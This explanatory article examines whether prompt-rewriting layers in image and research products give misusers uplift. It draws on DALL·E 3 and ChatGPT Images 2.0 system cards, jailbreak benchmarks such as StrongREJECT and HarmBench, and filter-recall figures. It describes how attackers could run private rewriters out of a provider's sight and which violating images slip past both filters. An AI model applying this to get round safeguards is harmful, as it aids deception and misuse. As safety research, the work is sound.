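# When Prompt Rewriting and Enhancement Layers Give Attackers Uplift

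## Rewriting layers and how uplift is measured

A rewriting layer is any component of an AI product that changes or expands a user's request before the main model acts on it. For example, a user might type "a dog on a beach" into an image service, and the image model receives a paragraph describing the breed, light and camera angle. Some search tools and research agents also rewrite requests, often without showing the user the new version. Companies add these layers because many people write short, vague requests, and models tend to do better with detailed ones.

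People who study misuse care about rewriting layers because a layer that turns a clumsy harmless request into an effective one might do the same for a harmful request. The usual word for this effect is uplift, meaning the increase in harmful capability a person gains from using a tool, compared with not using it.

### Why wording changes the result

Two people who want the same thing from a generative model can get quite different results by wording their prompts differently. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters with 1,893 participants, who each made at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture. The researchers randomly assigned them to OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt, then scored how closely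 the images matched the target.

People using DALL-E 3 did better than people using DALL-E 2. Running the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people changing how they wrote prompts once they saw what the newer model could do.

Automatic rewriting did not substitute for this, and it erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. A likely reason is that GPT-4 had the user's words but not the target picture, so any detail it added was a guess, and a wrong guess lowers the score in a copying task. A user with only a loose idea of what they wanted might well have benefited from the rewriting.

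Jahani and colleagues also offer a small formal model of the relation between skill and result. Output quality is Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the capacity of the model, s the user's skill at prompting and x the effort the user puts in. If each unit of effort costs k, a user who picks the best level of effort ends up with quality

Q* = 1 − k/(θs).

In an invented example with k at 0.1, a user with skill 0.4 reaches a quality of 0.50 on a model of capacity 0.5, and a user with skill 0.8 reaches 0.75. If the capacity doubles, they reach 0.75 and 0.875, so the gap between them halves. If a rewriting layer works like an increase in skill s, it should help the least skilled users most and matter less as the underlying models improve. Nobody has fitted this stylised model to harmful tasks, but it gives a reason to think that a finding about rewriters on a weak model may not carry over to a strong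 one.

### Four kinds of layer

The simplest layer is a one-pass prompt improver, which takes a prompt and returns a fuller version. Anthropic's *Use our prompt improver to optimize your prompts* describes one for developers that works in four steps, beginning with a search for examples already in the prompt. The sample input elsewhere in Anthropic's documentation is a request for a concise recipe, with a blank for the food. An improved version might add requests for quantities, timings and a fixed order of steps.

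A prompt optimiser is software that tries many wordings of a prompt and keeps those that score best on a chosen measure. For example, a company that wants a prompt for summarising customer emails might collect 200 emails with good summaries, have the optimiser test fifty wordings against them, and keep the one that scores best. The result depends on the measure, because the optimiser selects wordings only by their score.

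Query expansion adds terms or whole alternative queries to a search so that it finds more relevant documents. For example, a search for "heart attack diet" also returns results for "myocardial infarction nutrition". This supplies vocabulary that a newcomer to a subject often lacks.

A planner is the part of an AI agent that works out the steps a request involves and assigns them, so the user can name a goal without specifying the steps. If a user asks it to find a city for a three-day conference, the planner might assign separate searches for venue prices, flights and hotel capacity, then have a model compare the results.

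Real products mix these. According to OpenAI's *Deep research*, the research feature in ChatGPT first uses an intermediate model to ask the user clarifying questions. An intermediate model then writes a more detailed prompt from the original request and the answers before the research model starts work.

### Do models write better prompts than people?

A rewriter adds skill if it writes better prompts than the person it replaces. *AtelierEval* (May 2026), a benchmark, tests this for images. Its 360 tasks are split equally among open-ended briefs, briefs with strict requirements, and pictures to imitate. Eight models and 48 people (24 novices and 24 skilled users) each wrote prompts, with no chance to see the image and try again. Four image systems then turned the prompts into pictures, and a judge model scored the images on how good they looked and how many of the task's requirements they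 met.

The table compares the two groups of people with the three strongest models tested (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). For this comparison, the models were instructed to reason like a skilled prompter.

| Measure | Three strongest models | Novices | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look of the image (1 to 5), all tasks | 3.92–4.00 | 3.01 | 3.97 |
| Requirements met, all tasks | 65.1–65.4% | 56.9% | 76.7% |
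| Requirements met, strict briefs, GPT-Image-1 | 46.3–48.1% | 62.8% | 81.5% |
| Requirements met, imitation, GPT-Image-1 | 74.3–77.5% | 43.8% | 70.4% |

*AtelierEval* describes the top models as on par with skilled users, which is true of how the images look. Skilled users are better at meeting the requirements, leading by about eleven points overall, and on strict briefs even novices beat the models comfortably. The models beat both groups when they have a picture to imitate.

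On the strict briefs, GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI image system with a built-in rewriter, met 69.6% of the requirements when the researchers gave it the task description directly. When a leading model rewrote the description first, the figure dropped to about 47%. On Flux Pro, an image system with no built-in rewriter, the same step raised the figure slightly, from 32.2% to 37.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to conflict between the external and built-in rewriting. So, at least on harmless image tasks, the benefits of two rewriting layers do not simply add up, and an attacker who puts a private rewriter in front of a service that already has one may gain less than expected.

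### Who runs the layer

The safety implications of a rewriter depend on who runs it. If a provider such as OpenAI or Google builds it into the product, the company has both the original request and the rewritten one, and it can refuse, edit or filter either.

A developer who builds an app on someone else's model may choose or need to add their own layer. For example, OpenAI's deep research API leaves out the clarifying questions that ChatGPT users get, so developers who want them have to add that step themselves. The developer then sees the original request, while the model's provider may see only the layer's output.

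An attacker can also run a rewriter privately and paste the rewritten request into the target model, which produces the answer, image or action. The target model's provider never sees the original wording, and no company can switch the rewriter off.

### Defining uplift

To say whether a layer adds harm, one has to compare results with the layer on and off. Let x be a request, R the rewriter, M the target model, and h a harm score between 0 and 1 for how far an output would help somebody carry out the harmful request. The uplift from the layer is then

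U = E[h(M(R(x)))] − E[h(M(x))].

E is the average over all the requests in a test and over the randomness in the model's outputs. The left-hand term is average harm with the rewriter, and the right-hand term is average harm when the same model receives the original requests. U is positive if the layer increased average harm and negative if it reduced it.

Measuring uplift requires giving attacks with and without the rewriter the same number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in ninety attempts is about 60%. A rewriter that sends many versions of a request could therefore look dangerous only because it makes more attempts.

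U alone doesn't settle whether a product gives attackers anything new. For that one needs another comparison, with the best tool the attacker could use instead. Call that tool B:

V = E[h(M(R(x)))] − E[h(B(x))].

B could be a search engine, a freely downloadable model, or a rewriter on the attacker's own computer. A layer can have a large U but a V of zero if attackers already have something just as good.

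The choice of B is contentious. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that it can make sense to compare a new model with other available models instead of with the web, but warns against relying on that comparison alone. Each release could then look only slightly worse than the last while total risk climbed quickly. The web is a moving baseline too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines now include AI, so a control group with "only" internet access may get AI help anyway. And the right B differs from one attacker to the next, because, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* stresses, a state laboratory starts with resources that a novice lacks. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

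Uplift can be measured as a difference or a ratio. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) subtracts the risk that exists without an AI assistant from the risk with a safeguarded one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer to divide a person's performance with AI by the same person's performance without it. This ratio is easy to compare across tasks. It goes to infinity when the person could do nothing unaided, which they treat as a warning sign of a new capability.

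Reporting uplift as a ratio or as a difference changes how large it sounds. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions as novices with only the internet, where 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a little over three times as high, or a difference of about 12 percentage points. A difference works well for comparing results with a layer on and off, because it can be added up across requests and stays finite when the baseline is zero.

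Vaccaro and colleagues would have a deeper objection to U, which scores outputs without measuring what a person can do with them. They argue that red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, usually stops once harmful content appears, and that reports on it rarely include a baseline of what people could do with conventional tools. They want at least three test conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The criticism is fair because U is a stand-in for uplift in the full sense, and a rewriter could raise the score of an answer that its reader still can't use.

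### Compliance and usefulness

Everything now depends on h. Most published tests use a simpler measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a test counts as answered rather than refused. It measures compliance but not the quality of the answers.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test set built around the gap between a model not refusing and a model giving useful help. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse, and papers on jailbreaks often report success rates near 100%. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one published result, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. The original test had counted a success because the model had not refused, but an attacker would have learned nothing.

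Their test set has 313 forbidden requests in six categories, all with answers that a grader can check. A judge model decides whether the target refused and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The StrongREJECT score is zero for a refusal and for a willing answer with no content. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses on a scale of 0 to 1, a method that searches for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT score was off by 0.01.

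Souly and colleagues suspected that models that comply with jailbroken requests can answer poorly because the jailbreaks themselves damage performance. To test this without interference from refusals, they applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden requests on a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and to harmless exam questions on GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models also tended to lower the quality of the answers.

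*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) later named this loss, which has since become less reassuring. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found an average loss of 33.1% in Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% in the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. There is also less reason to expect the loss from a rewriter that produces clear, detailed prose, as most commercial rewriters aim to do.

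The measured success rate still depends heavily on the scoring method. Nguyen and colleagues tested one family of attacks on three small, older open models and found a success rate of 96.0% when they searched for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when they used a judge that followed the StrongREJECT criteria. They reviewed 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely repeated the request.

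Two other test sets recur in this literature. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. Many of the 510 were chosen because a search engine would be little help with them. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so that testers can also detect systems that refuse too much.

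A rewriter can reduce a model's compliance with harmful requests while increasing the harm. In an invented example, a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests, and the answers have an average usefulness of 0.3. With a rewriter in front, it answers only 8, but their average usefulness is 0.7.

| | Without rewriter | With rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered, out of 100 | 10 | 8 |
| Average usefulness of an answer | 0.3 | 0.7 |
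| Total harm points | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Average harm per request | 0.030 | 0.056 |

Harm nearly doubles (U is +0.026) even though the attack success rate falls from 10% to 8%. A company that tracked only the success rate would report an improvement. At a usefulness of 0.7, the rewriter reduces harm only if the model answers four or fewer of the requests. If another tool would have given the attacker 6 points, V is slightly negative, and the attacker gains nothing by choosing this product.

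The sum treats seven answers at 0.1 as being as bad as one at 0.7, which is surely wrong for many kinds of harm. Someone may need only one complete answer and get nothing useful from seven vague ones. An average can hide this difference, which is a reason to look at the best answers in a test as well.

### Two expectations

Average harm is a × q, where a is the share of requests answered and q is the average usefulness of those answers. A rewriter can change either one, and people who think about these layers tend to expect opposite effects.

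One might expect a rewriter to raise q by supplying the skill a novice lacks. The study by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support, because models working alone often beat novices who were using models. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone, against 0.25 for the novices. The novices were getting perhaps half of what the model could give, and a layer that improved their questions might close part of that gap.

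*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In that trial, novices did physical laboratory work, and access to language models did not improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, though few people in either group finished it. One explanation the researchers offer is that the participants lacked the prompting expertise to use the models well. The hard part may instead have been the bench work, which a prompt rewriter cannot do.

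The layer could instead give the provider an extra chance to remove harm, because the rewriter reads the request first and writes the text that the target model will see. It can refuse, which lowers a, or keep the acceptable part of the request and drop the rest, which lowers q. Even a rewriter with no safety instructions may hinder an attacker. Jahani and colleagues found that rewriting pulled images away from what people were trying to make, and if that result carries over, an attacker with a precise aim would have the same problem.

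Both effects can occur in one product. In the invented example, the model answers fewer requests but gives better answers to the ones it does answer. The layer adds another chance to remove harm only when a provider or developer runs it, because attackers who run their own rewriter have no reason to take anything out.

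## How DALL·E 3 rewrote prompts

OpenAI put a rewriting layer in front of its image model DALL·E 3 when it added the model to ChatGPT in October 2023. Users typed their requests to the language model GPT-4, which then wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3. The main source on how this worked is OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the company's safety measures and some of its tests.

### From request to picture

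Suppose a user asked for a picture of a famous footballer drinking Coca-Cola on a beach. ChatGPT could refuse immediately. The request also had to pass blocklists of banned terms, including some public figures' names, and safety filters, which are separate classifiers that block any prompt or output they flag as breaking policy.

If the request got through, GPT-4 rewrote it. OpenAI wanted the rewrite to leave out public figures' names, describe branded objects generically and give people specific attributes, so the footballer might become an athletic man in his thirties with a can of cola. GPT-4 also filled in details the user had left vague, such as the lighting or the state of the sea. DALL·E 3 then generated the picture, which image classifiers could block before the user saw it.

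One of these classifiers checked for sexual content. When it found some, the system could send the prompt back to DALL·E 3 with a setting that steered the image away from such content. This was mostly a remedy for an early version's tendency to sometimes produce suggestive images in response to innocent requests. On prompts that OpenAI chose to provoke such images, the rate at which they appeared fell to 0.7% at launch.

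The rewriter did two jobs. The first was to add detail. An OpenAI employee explained in *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that DALL·E 3 had learned from very detailed prompts, even for simple images, and performed best with them. The second job was to enforce policy, which led the news site The Decoder to call the rewriter a stealth moderation system in *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*. That seems a fair description of what users experienced, although OpenAI had published what it was doing.

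Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the documentation for DALL·E 3 on its Azure cloud service, shows how much text the layer could add. The sample request, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", has six words, and the rewritten version has 86. The rewrite adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, green parks, the water of Puget Sound and the snowy peak of Mount Rainier.

A user can get all this without knowing anything about Seattle. That is convenient for someone who wants a watercolour, but someone faking a news photograph from a city they had never visited would get the same help with local detail, provided the request passed the other checks.

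### Keeping public figures out

OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from an early trial and found public figures in about 3,500 images, or just under 2.6%. In response, it increased refusals, extended its blocklist and added an image classifier to detect public figures. It then ran two tests.

For one test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts that asked for public figures. The early system produced a public figure in 2.5% of the images, and the launch version produced none. If each prompt yielded one image, a system that produced public figures 0.6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in this test.

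The other test used 500 real prompts from the trial. OpenAI had found these prompts likely to produce images of public figures, though the requests for them were less direct.

| What happened at launch | Share of the 500 prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused | 29.0% |
| A picture with no public figure | about 36.5% |
| A picture with a public figure | about 0.7% |

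These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how much the rewriter contributed. At most, it accounts for the 36.5% of prompts that led to an acceptable picture, and some of those might have turned out fine without it. The image component's refusals are more informative. ChatGPT passed about 66% of the prompts to the image component, which refused nearly 44% of them. Either the rewriting often failed to remove the public figure, or the later checks blocked many harmless pictures. OpenAI doesn't separate the two.

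### The better rewriter that OpenAI left out

OpenAI also tried having a second model revise GPT-4's text before DALL·E 3 received it. It varied whether it used this second model and whether it had tuned the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user message.

| Second rewriting model | Original system prompt | Tuned system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (the version released) |
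| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with extra training for the task | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Tuning the instructions added about three points on its own, while a second model added between ten and thirteen. OpenAI still released the version that scored 64.0, citing trade-offs in latency, performance and user experience. A second model makes users wait longer before image generation starts.

The scores in this table rate how closely the rewritten prompts followed OpenAI's idea of good behaviour, particularly in describing people more variedly. They appear in the part of the card about bias and don't measure safety from misuse, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI knowingly shipped a less safe product. OpenAI adds that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so 77.1 is not a percentage. The table does show that a company may turn down a better rewriter because it is slower. The same pressure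 would apply to a rewriter that was better at removing harm.

### Which faults matter for misuse

OpenAI admitted that rewriting could change what a request meant. In one example, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed the scenery as well as the man. In another, the rewriting layer applied its rule about describing people to a scene of tiny potato kings that had no people in it, and added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the potato citizens.

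These are accuracy problems, and safety edits can cause them too. *OVERT* (2025), a test set for over-refusal in image models, includes rewritten prompts in which replacing a sensitive word often changed the meaning of the whole prompt.

Researchers have studied bias in prompt rewriting much more closely than misuse. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found the word "traditional" in 88.46% of DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts about cooking. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 8,960 prompts about everyday scenes to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's later GPT-Image 1.5. The rewriters added snow and birch trees to Finnish scenes, even when the subject was advertising or politics, and added pyramids and sphinxes to Egyptian ones.

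Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewritten words caused what appeared in the pictures. For four English-speaking settings, they gave original and rewritten prompts from GPT-Image 1.5 to two open image models that have no rewriter. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception because the image models added some clichés of their own.

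None of this is misuse, but it shows that a rewriter can add content the user never requested and that this content reaches the final image.

The early model sometimes drew a real celebrity in response to an abstract request such as "a famous pop-star". It could also do so after the rewriter had removed a person's name for safety. In the card's examples, the rewriter replaced names with descriptions, changing LeBron James to a professional basketball player, for instance, but the model sometimes drew the real person anyway.

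So a fake picture of a real person could come from text with no name in it. A name blocklist applied to the rewritten prompt would have found nothing, and only a check on the finished picture could catch the likeness. This seems to me the most useful finding in the card for anyone designing a rewriting layer, because it shows that the layer can clean up the wording of a request without cleaning up the result.

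The card also reports that OpenAI's red teamers found minimal risk from diagrams and instructions for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, partly because the images were full of scientific errors. They got only limited results with forged official documents and concluded that other software did the job better, so the uplift over an attacker's best alternative was probably zero or less. Realistic pictures of events that never happened were a more serious concern. The red teamers could produce them, and how believable they looked depended partly on visual style, which is one of the things a rewriter fills in.

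### Rewriting first, filtering second

On Azure, the rewriter revised the prompt before Microsoft's content filter evaluated it. The filter also evaluated the finished image where applicable. If it blocked either one, the developer received a notice with the category and severity of the problem. Microsoft describes the rewriting itself as a safety measure, with guidance meant to reduce requests for public figures, trademarked characters and sexual, hateful or violent content.

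The order matters because a filter that checks only the rewritten prompt may miss signs of intent in the original. Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear whether the filter also checked the original. In ChatGPT, classifiers checked the messages between the user and the chatbot, which included the user's original wording.

Developers on Azure could not turn off or customise the rewriter. OpenAI had the same rule for its own API, according to documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*. The documentation also suggested wording that developers could add to a prompt to keep the result closer to their request.

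The rule was not absolute, because the rewriter was a language model that partly followed instructions about how much to rewrite. For the "no rewriting" group in their copying experiment, Jahani and colleagues put a hidden instruction in front of each prompt, which greatly reduced the rewriting but did not stop it. Their experiment therefore compared heavy rewriting with light rewriting, and it does not show whether such an instruction would also have weakened the safety edits.

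Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on March 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists May 12, 2026 as the date OpenAI removed the model from its own developer service. OpenAI scheduled ChatGPT's last dedicated DALL-E tool to close on August 30, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* (2026). DALL·E 3's successor in ChatGPT can reason about a request before generating an image.

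### Google's and Venice's rewriters

Other companies let developers decide whether to use the layer. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a rewriter for Google's image model, Imagen, that is on by default but that developers can turn off. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool for the video model Veo that can add camera movements and sound effects to prompts. Venice, an AI service with its own image tools, leaves its "prompt enhancement" off unless a developer turns it on.

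| Service | Default | Can developers turn it off? | Can developers see the new text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 on Azure (retired) | On | No | Yes |
| Imagen 3 and 4 | On | Yes | If the original is under 30 words |
| Veo 2 | On | Yes | If the original is under 30 words |
| Venice | Off | Yes | Yes, whenever a rewrite is used |

Google documents how to turn off prompt enhancement only for Veo 2. Resellers disagree about newer versions. Runware describes enhancement as always active in Veo 3.1, while Vercel lists it as an optional setting.

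Parts of this table are already out of date. In March 2026, Google Cloud (2026) told developers to migrate from its Imagen endpoints before June 30. Releasebot's *Vertex AI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the notices, lists Imagen 4 and Veo 2 among the models to replace. Google directs developers to its Gemini models for image work.

The last column concerns developers. Someone using an app built on one of these services sees the rewritten prompt only if the app displays it. Google's own console is an exception, since its "Help me write" button shows the rewritten prompt and lets the user edit it before generating anything. This helps accuracy, but it would also show a novice attacker what a better prompt looks like.

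Google's 30-word rule limits outside testing. Safety testers can't see how the rewriter changed their longer prompts, so they can't tell whether the rewriter or the image model added something harmful. Developers can still see many of the biggest changes, because a rewriter has the most to add to short prompts. Companies can also withdraw access altogether, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did with its rewritten prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's image system but had to drop it as a result.

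Letting users turn off a prompt rewriter is a weakness if the product relies on it for safety, because attackers can turn it off too. Google and Venice present their rewriters mainly as ways to improve quality. An earlier version of Google Cloud's page advised turning the rewriter off for complex prompts, which could otherwise give undesirable results. If Venice's rewriter fails, the system uses the original prompt. That is sensible for a quality tool, but if a product relied on the rewriter to remove harmful content, the same design would let the unedited request through.

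Venice also charges $0.04 per rewrite, and each rewrite can delay generation by up to about 30 seconds. The delay makes OpenAI's reluctance to add a second rewriting model easier to understand.

### The missing comparison

There appears to be no published test comparing how much harmful output DALL·E 3, Google's models or Venice produced with and without the rewriter. Without such a test, we can't tell whether these layers gave attackers uplift or reduced it. OpenAI's data on public figures is the closest evidence for a deployed product, but OpenAI changed several safeguards at once between the early and launch versions of DALL·E 3.

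Research systems offer some indirect evidence. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) suspected that image models with strong language skills might make unsafe prompts worse by elaborating on them. They asked three such models to rephrase 30 unsafe prompts and scored the wording for toxicity from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247, depending on the model. This is only weak evidence against their suspicion, because a toxicity score reflects offensive language and a politely worded prompt can still produce the same picture.

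Their results on images are more useful. The researchers had made the 30 prompts by expanding simple ones by hand with more detail, some of it harmful. With a safety filter screening the images, six of seven models produced a smaller share of unsafe images from the long prompts than from the short ones. The share rose only for Bagel, an open model from ByteDance, from 26.7% to 32.7%. So extra detail did not reliably make unsafe images more likely, at least on this small set.

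Leng and colleagues found one way detail could help an attacker. When GPT-4o expanded descriptions of ordinary photographs, language-capable image models drew pictures from them that were harder to recognise as fake, even for retrained detectors. This matters for disinformation, where much of the harm comes from fakes being hard to detect. A test that only counted unsafe images would miss this effect because the pictures' content was harmless.

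Developers have begun to build explicit safety functions into newer rewriters. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents an open image model, describes a rewriter that identifies unsafe requests and cleans them up before generation. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) tests a research system with the same aim. Its designers found that rewritten prompts could still produce unsafe pictures, so they added an image check and a second attempt with a safer style, much as OpenAI had done with sexual content.

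The missing test would not be hard to run on a service that lets users turn rewriting off, though keeping the number of attempts equal needs some care because services differ in how many rewrites they produce per request. In Imagen's documentation, a sample request for two pictures of a raccoon in a top hat returns two different rewritten prompts, while Venice uses one rewrite for every picture in a request. If users can't turn rewriting off, testers could follow Urman and colleagues and run the original and rewritten prompts through an open image model. That would isolate the effect of the wording, but it would leave out the refusals and filters that stopped most of the risky prompts in OpenAI's own test.

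## How ChatGPT Images 2.0 reasons before drawing

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on April 21, 2026 with an optional thinking mode, which researches and develops a user's request before drawing. The standard setting, instant mode, starts drawing much sooner. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports safety results for both modes on the same prompts, which comes close to the with-and-without comparison missing for DALL·E 3.

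### What thinking mode adds

Suppose a user asks for a poster of this week's tide times in Whitby. In instant mode, the system might draw a good-looking poster with made-up times. In thinking mode, it can look up the tide table and plan the layout before drawing, so the user doesn't have to supply the facts or the design. DALL·E 3's rewriter could use only what GPT-4 had learned in training.

One prompt in thinking mode can also produce up to eight images with consistent characters and style, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. At launch, OpenAI offered the mode only to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

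The Decoder tried both modes on a complicated but harmless prompt for a photograph of a horse riding an astronaut, with a monkey on a tiger in the foreground. Both modes rendered the details well, but the instant image looked slightly artificial, while the thinking image looked more like a real photograph. This is only one prompt, but if the difference is general, thinking mode would produce more convincing fake news photographs.

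Instant mode may still involve some reasoning. OpenAI attributes reasoning and tools to thinking mode, but The Decoder describes the model as reasoning for more or less time depending on the mode. Comparing the two modes could therefore show the effect of more reasoning versus less, rather than reasoning versus none.

### The test and its results

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break its rules, covering violence, sexual content and every other category it tracks. It ran them in both modes. A judge model assessed each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the image violated policy.

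OpenAI then checked whether two safety filters would have stopped each violating image. The prompt layer screens the request, and the image layer screens the picture. In the product, a block by either filter keeps the image from the user. The table gives each filter's recall, the share of violating images it catches.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
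| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of the two combined | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images that both layers missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often as the instant model. OpenAI attributes this to training in safe completion, which means fulfilling the acceptable part of a request and leaving out the harmful part. If a user asked for a gory picture of a battlefield, a safe completion might show smoke, mud and exhausted soldiers without the gore. OpenAI says the instant model is more likely to draw what the user requests.

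OpenAI has kept this approach in its text models. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model got better at safely completing unsafe requests and at not refusing harmless ones.

However, the filters caught a smaller share of the violating images that remained. If v is the share of images that violate policy and c is the combined recall, the share of all images that violate policy and get through is v(1 − c):

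- Instant mode: 0.2201 × 0.0394 = 0.0087
- Thinking mode: 0.0668 × 0.1250 = 0.0084

Violations became 3.3 times rarer, but the filters became 3.2 times more likely to miss one, so the rate of violations that got past the filters barely changed. The remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance. If every image is treated as independent, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 0.4 percentage points in either direction, which is nearly half of that rate.

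Using the earlier notation for uplift, let h be 1 for a violating image and 0 for any other, and treat instant mode as the condition without the layer. U is −0.153 before filtering, a large reduction in harm, but only −0.0003 after filtering. Thinking mode therefore looks like a major safety improvement when measured at the image generator, but makes almost no difference to what reaches users.

### What thinking mode removed

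The published counts also show which violations disappeared. The table below sorts them by which filter would have caught them, per 1,000 images generated.

| Violating images per 1,000 | Instant mode | Thinking mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by both layers | 150.7 | 24.9 | −83% |
| Caught by the image layer only | 41.5 | 26.5 | −36% |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 19.3 | 7.1 | −63% |
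| Missed by both layers | 8.7 | 8.4 | −4% |

Thinking mode mostly removed images that the filters would have blocked anyway. It had almost no effect on images that both filters missed, the only ones that matter to an attacker using the finished product.

Thinking mode's extra safety is still worth having as a backup in case a filter breaks or attackers learn to get past it. With only the prompt layer working, 5.0% of instant-mode images would have violated policy and got through, compared with 3.5% in thinking mode. With only the image layer, the figures would have been 2.8% and 1.5%.

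### Why recall fell

The violating images in the two modes are different sets, and this alone could explain most of the fall in recall. Thinking mode may also make harmful images harder to detect, but the fall in recall is not enough to show that.

In an invented example, instant mode makes 200 obviously violating images and 20 subtle ones. The filters miss 1% of the obvious images and 35% of the subtle ones, which comes to 9 misses out of 220 and a recall of 96%. Thinking mode then turns three quarters of the obvious cases into harmless pictures. The filters and the subtle images stay the same, but the filters now miss an average of 7.5 violating images out of 70, and recall drops to 89%. These invented numbers are close to OpenAI's real ones.

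The prompt layer's recall fell the most, and the explanation depends on which text that layer scored. If it scored the user's original prompts, the text was the same in both modes, so it should have classified each prompt about the same way, and the fall would have to come from a change in which prompts still led to violations. If it scored a version that thinking mode had already developed, the new wording might have hidden signs of intent that were plain in the original. OpenAI doesn't specify which text the layer scored in this test. In the live product, the safety monitor checks all text that goes into the image tool, which could well include text the reasoning model wrote.

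This can't explain why the image layer's recall fell from 87.3% to 76.9% if that layer judged only the picture. Either the surviving violations were subtler to begin with, or thinking mode made them subtler. Comparing recall on only the prompts that produced a violating image in both modes could show which. OpenAI would already have this data from its own test.

The reruns add some uncertainty. The first run in thinking mode produced so few violating images that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to measure recall more accurately, which is why the table has 6,944 images for that mode. This isn't a problem if every prompt ran equally often, though one prompt could account for several of the 464 violations. But 6,944 is about 2.2 times 3,112, so either some prompts ran more often than others or some attempts were left out of the count. If OpenAI reran the prompts most likely to produce violations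 more often, the 6.7% overstates how often thinking mode produces violating images, and the recall figure gives too much weight to the hardest cases.

Thinking mode differs from instant mode in its reasoning, access to search and safety training, so even the drop from 22.0% to 6.7% doesn't show that reasoning makes an image system safer. OpenAI credits the training. A version with the same reasoning and search but no training in safe completion might have produced more violating images than instant mode. Separating the causes would take at least four versions of the model, with the research step on or off and the safety training on or off.

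### What the counts leave out

The test counts every violating image equally. If thinking mode makes images more realistic and factually accurate, its 8.4 missed images per 1,000 could do more damage than instant mode's 8.7. OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, the realism of Images 2.0 could allow more convincing deepfakes, but it didn't score the violating images from either mode for realism or usefulness.

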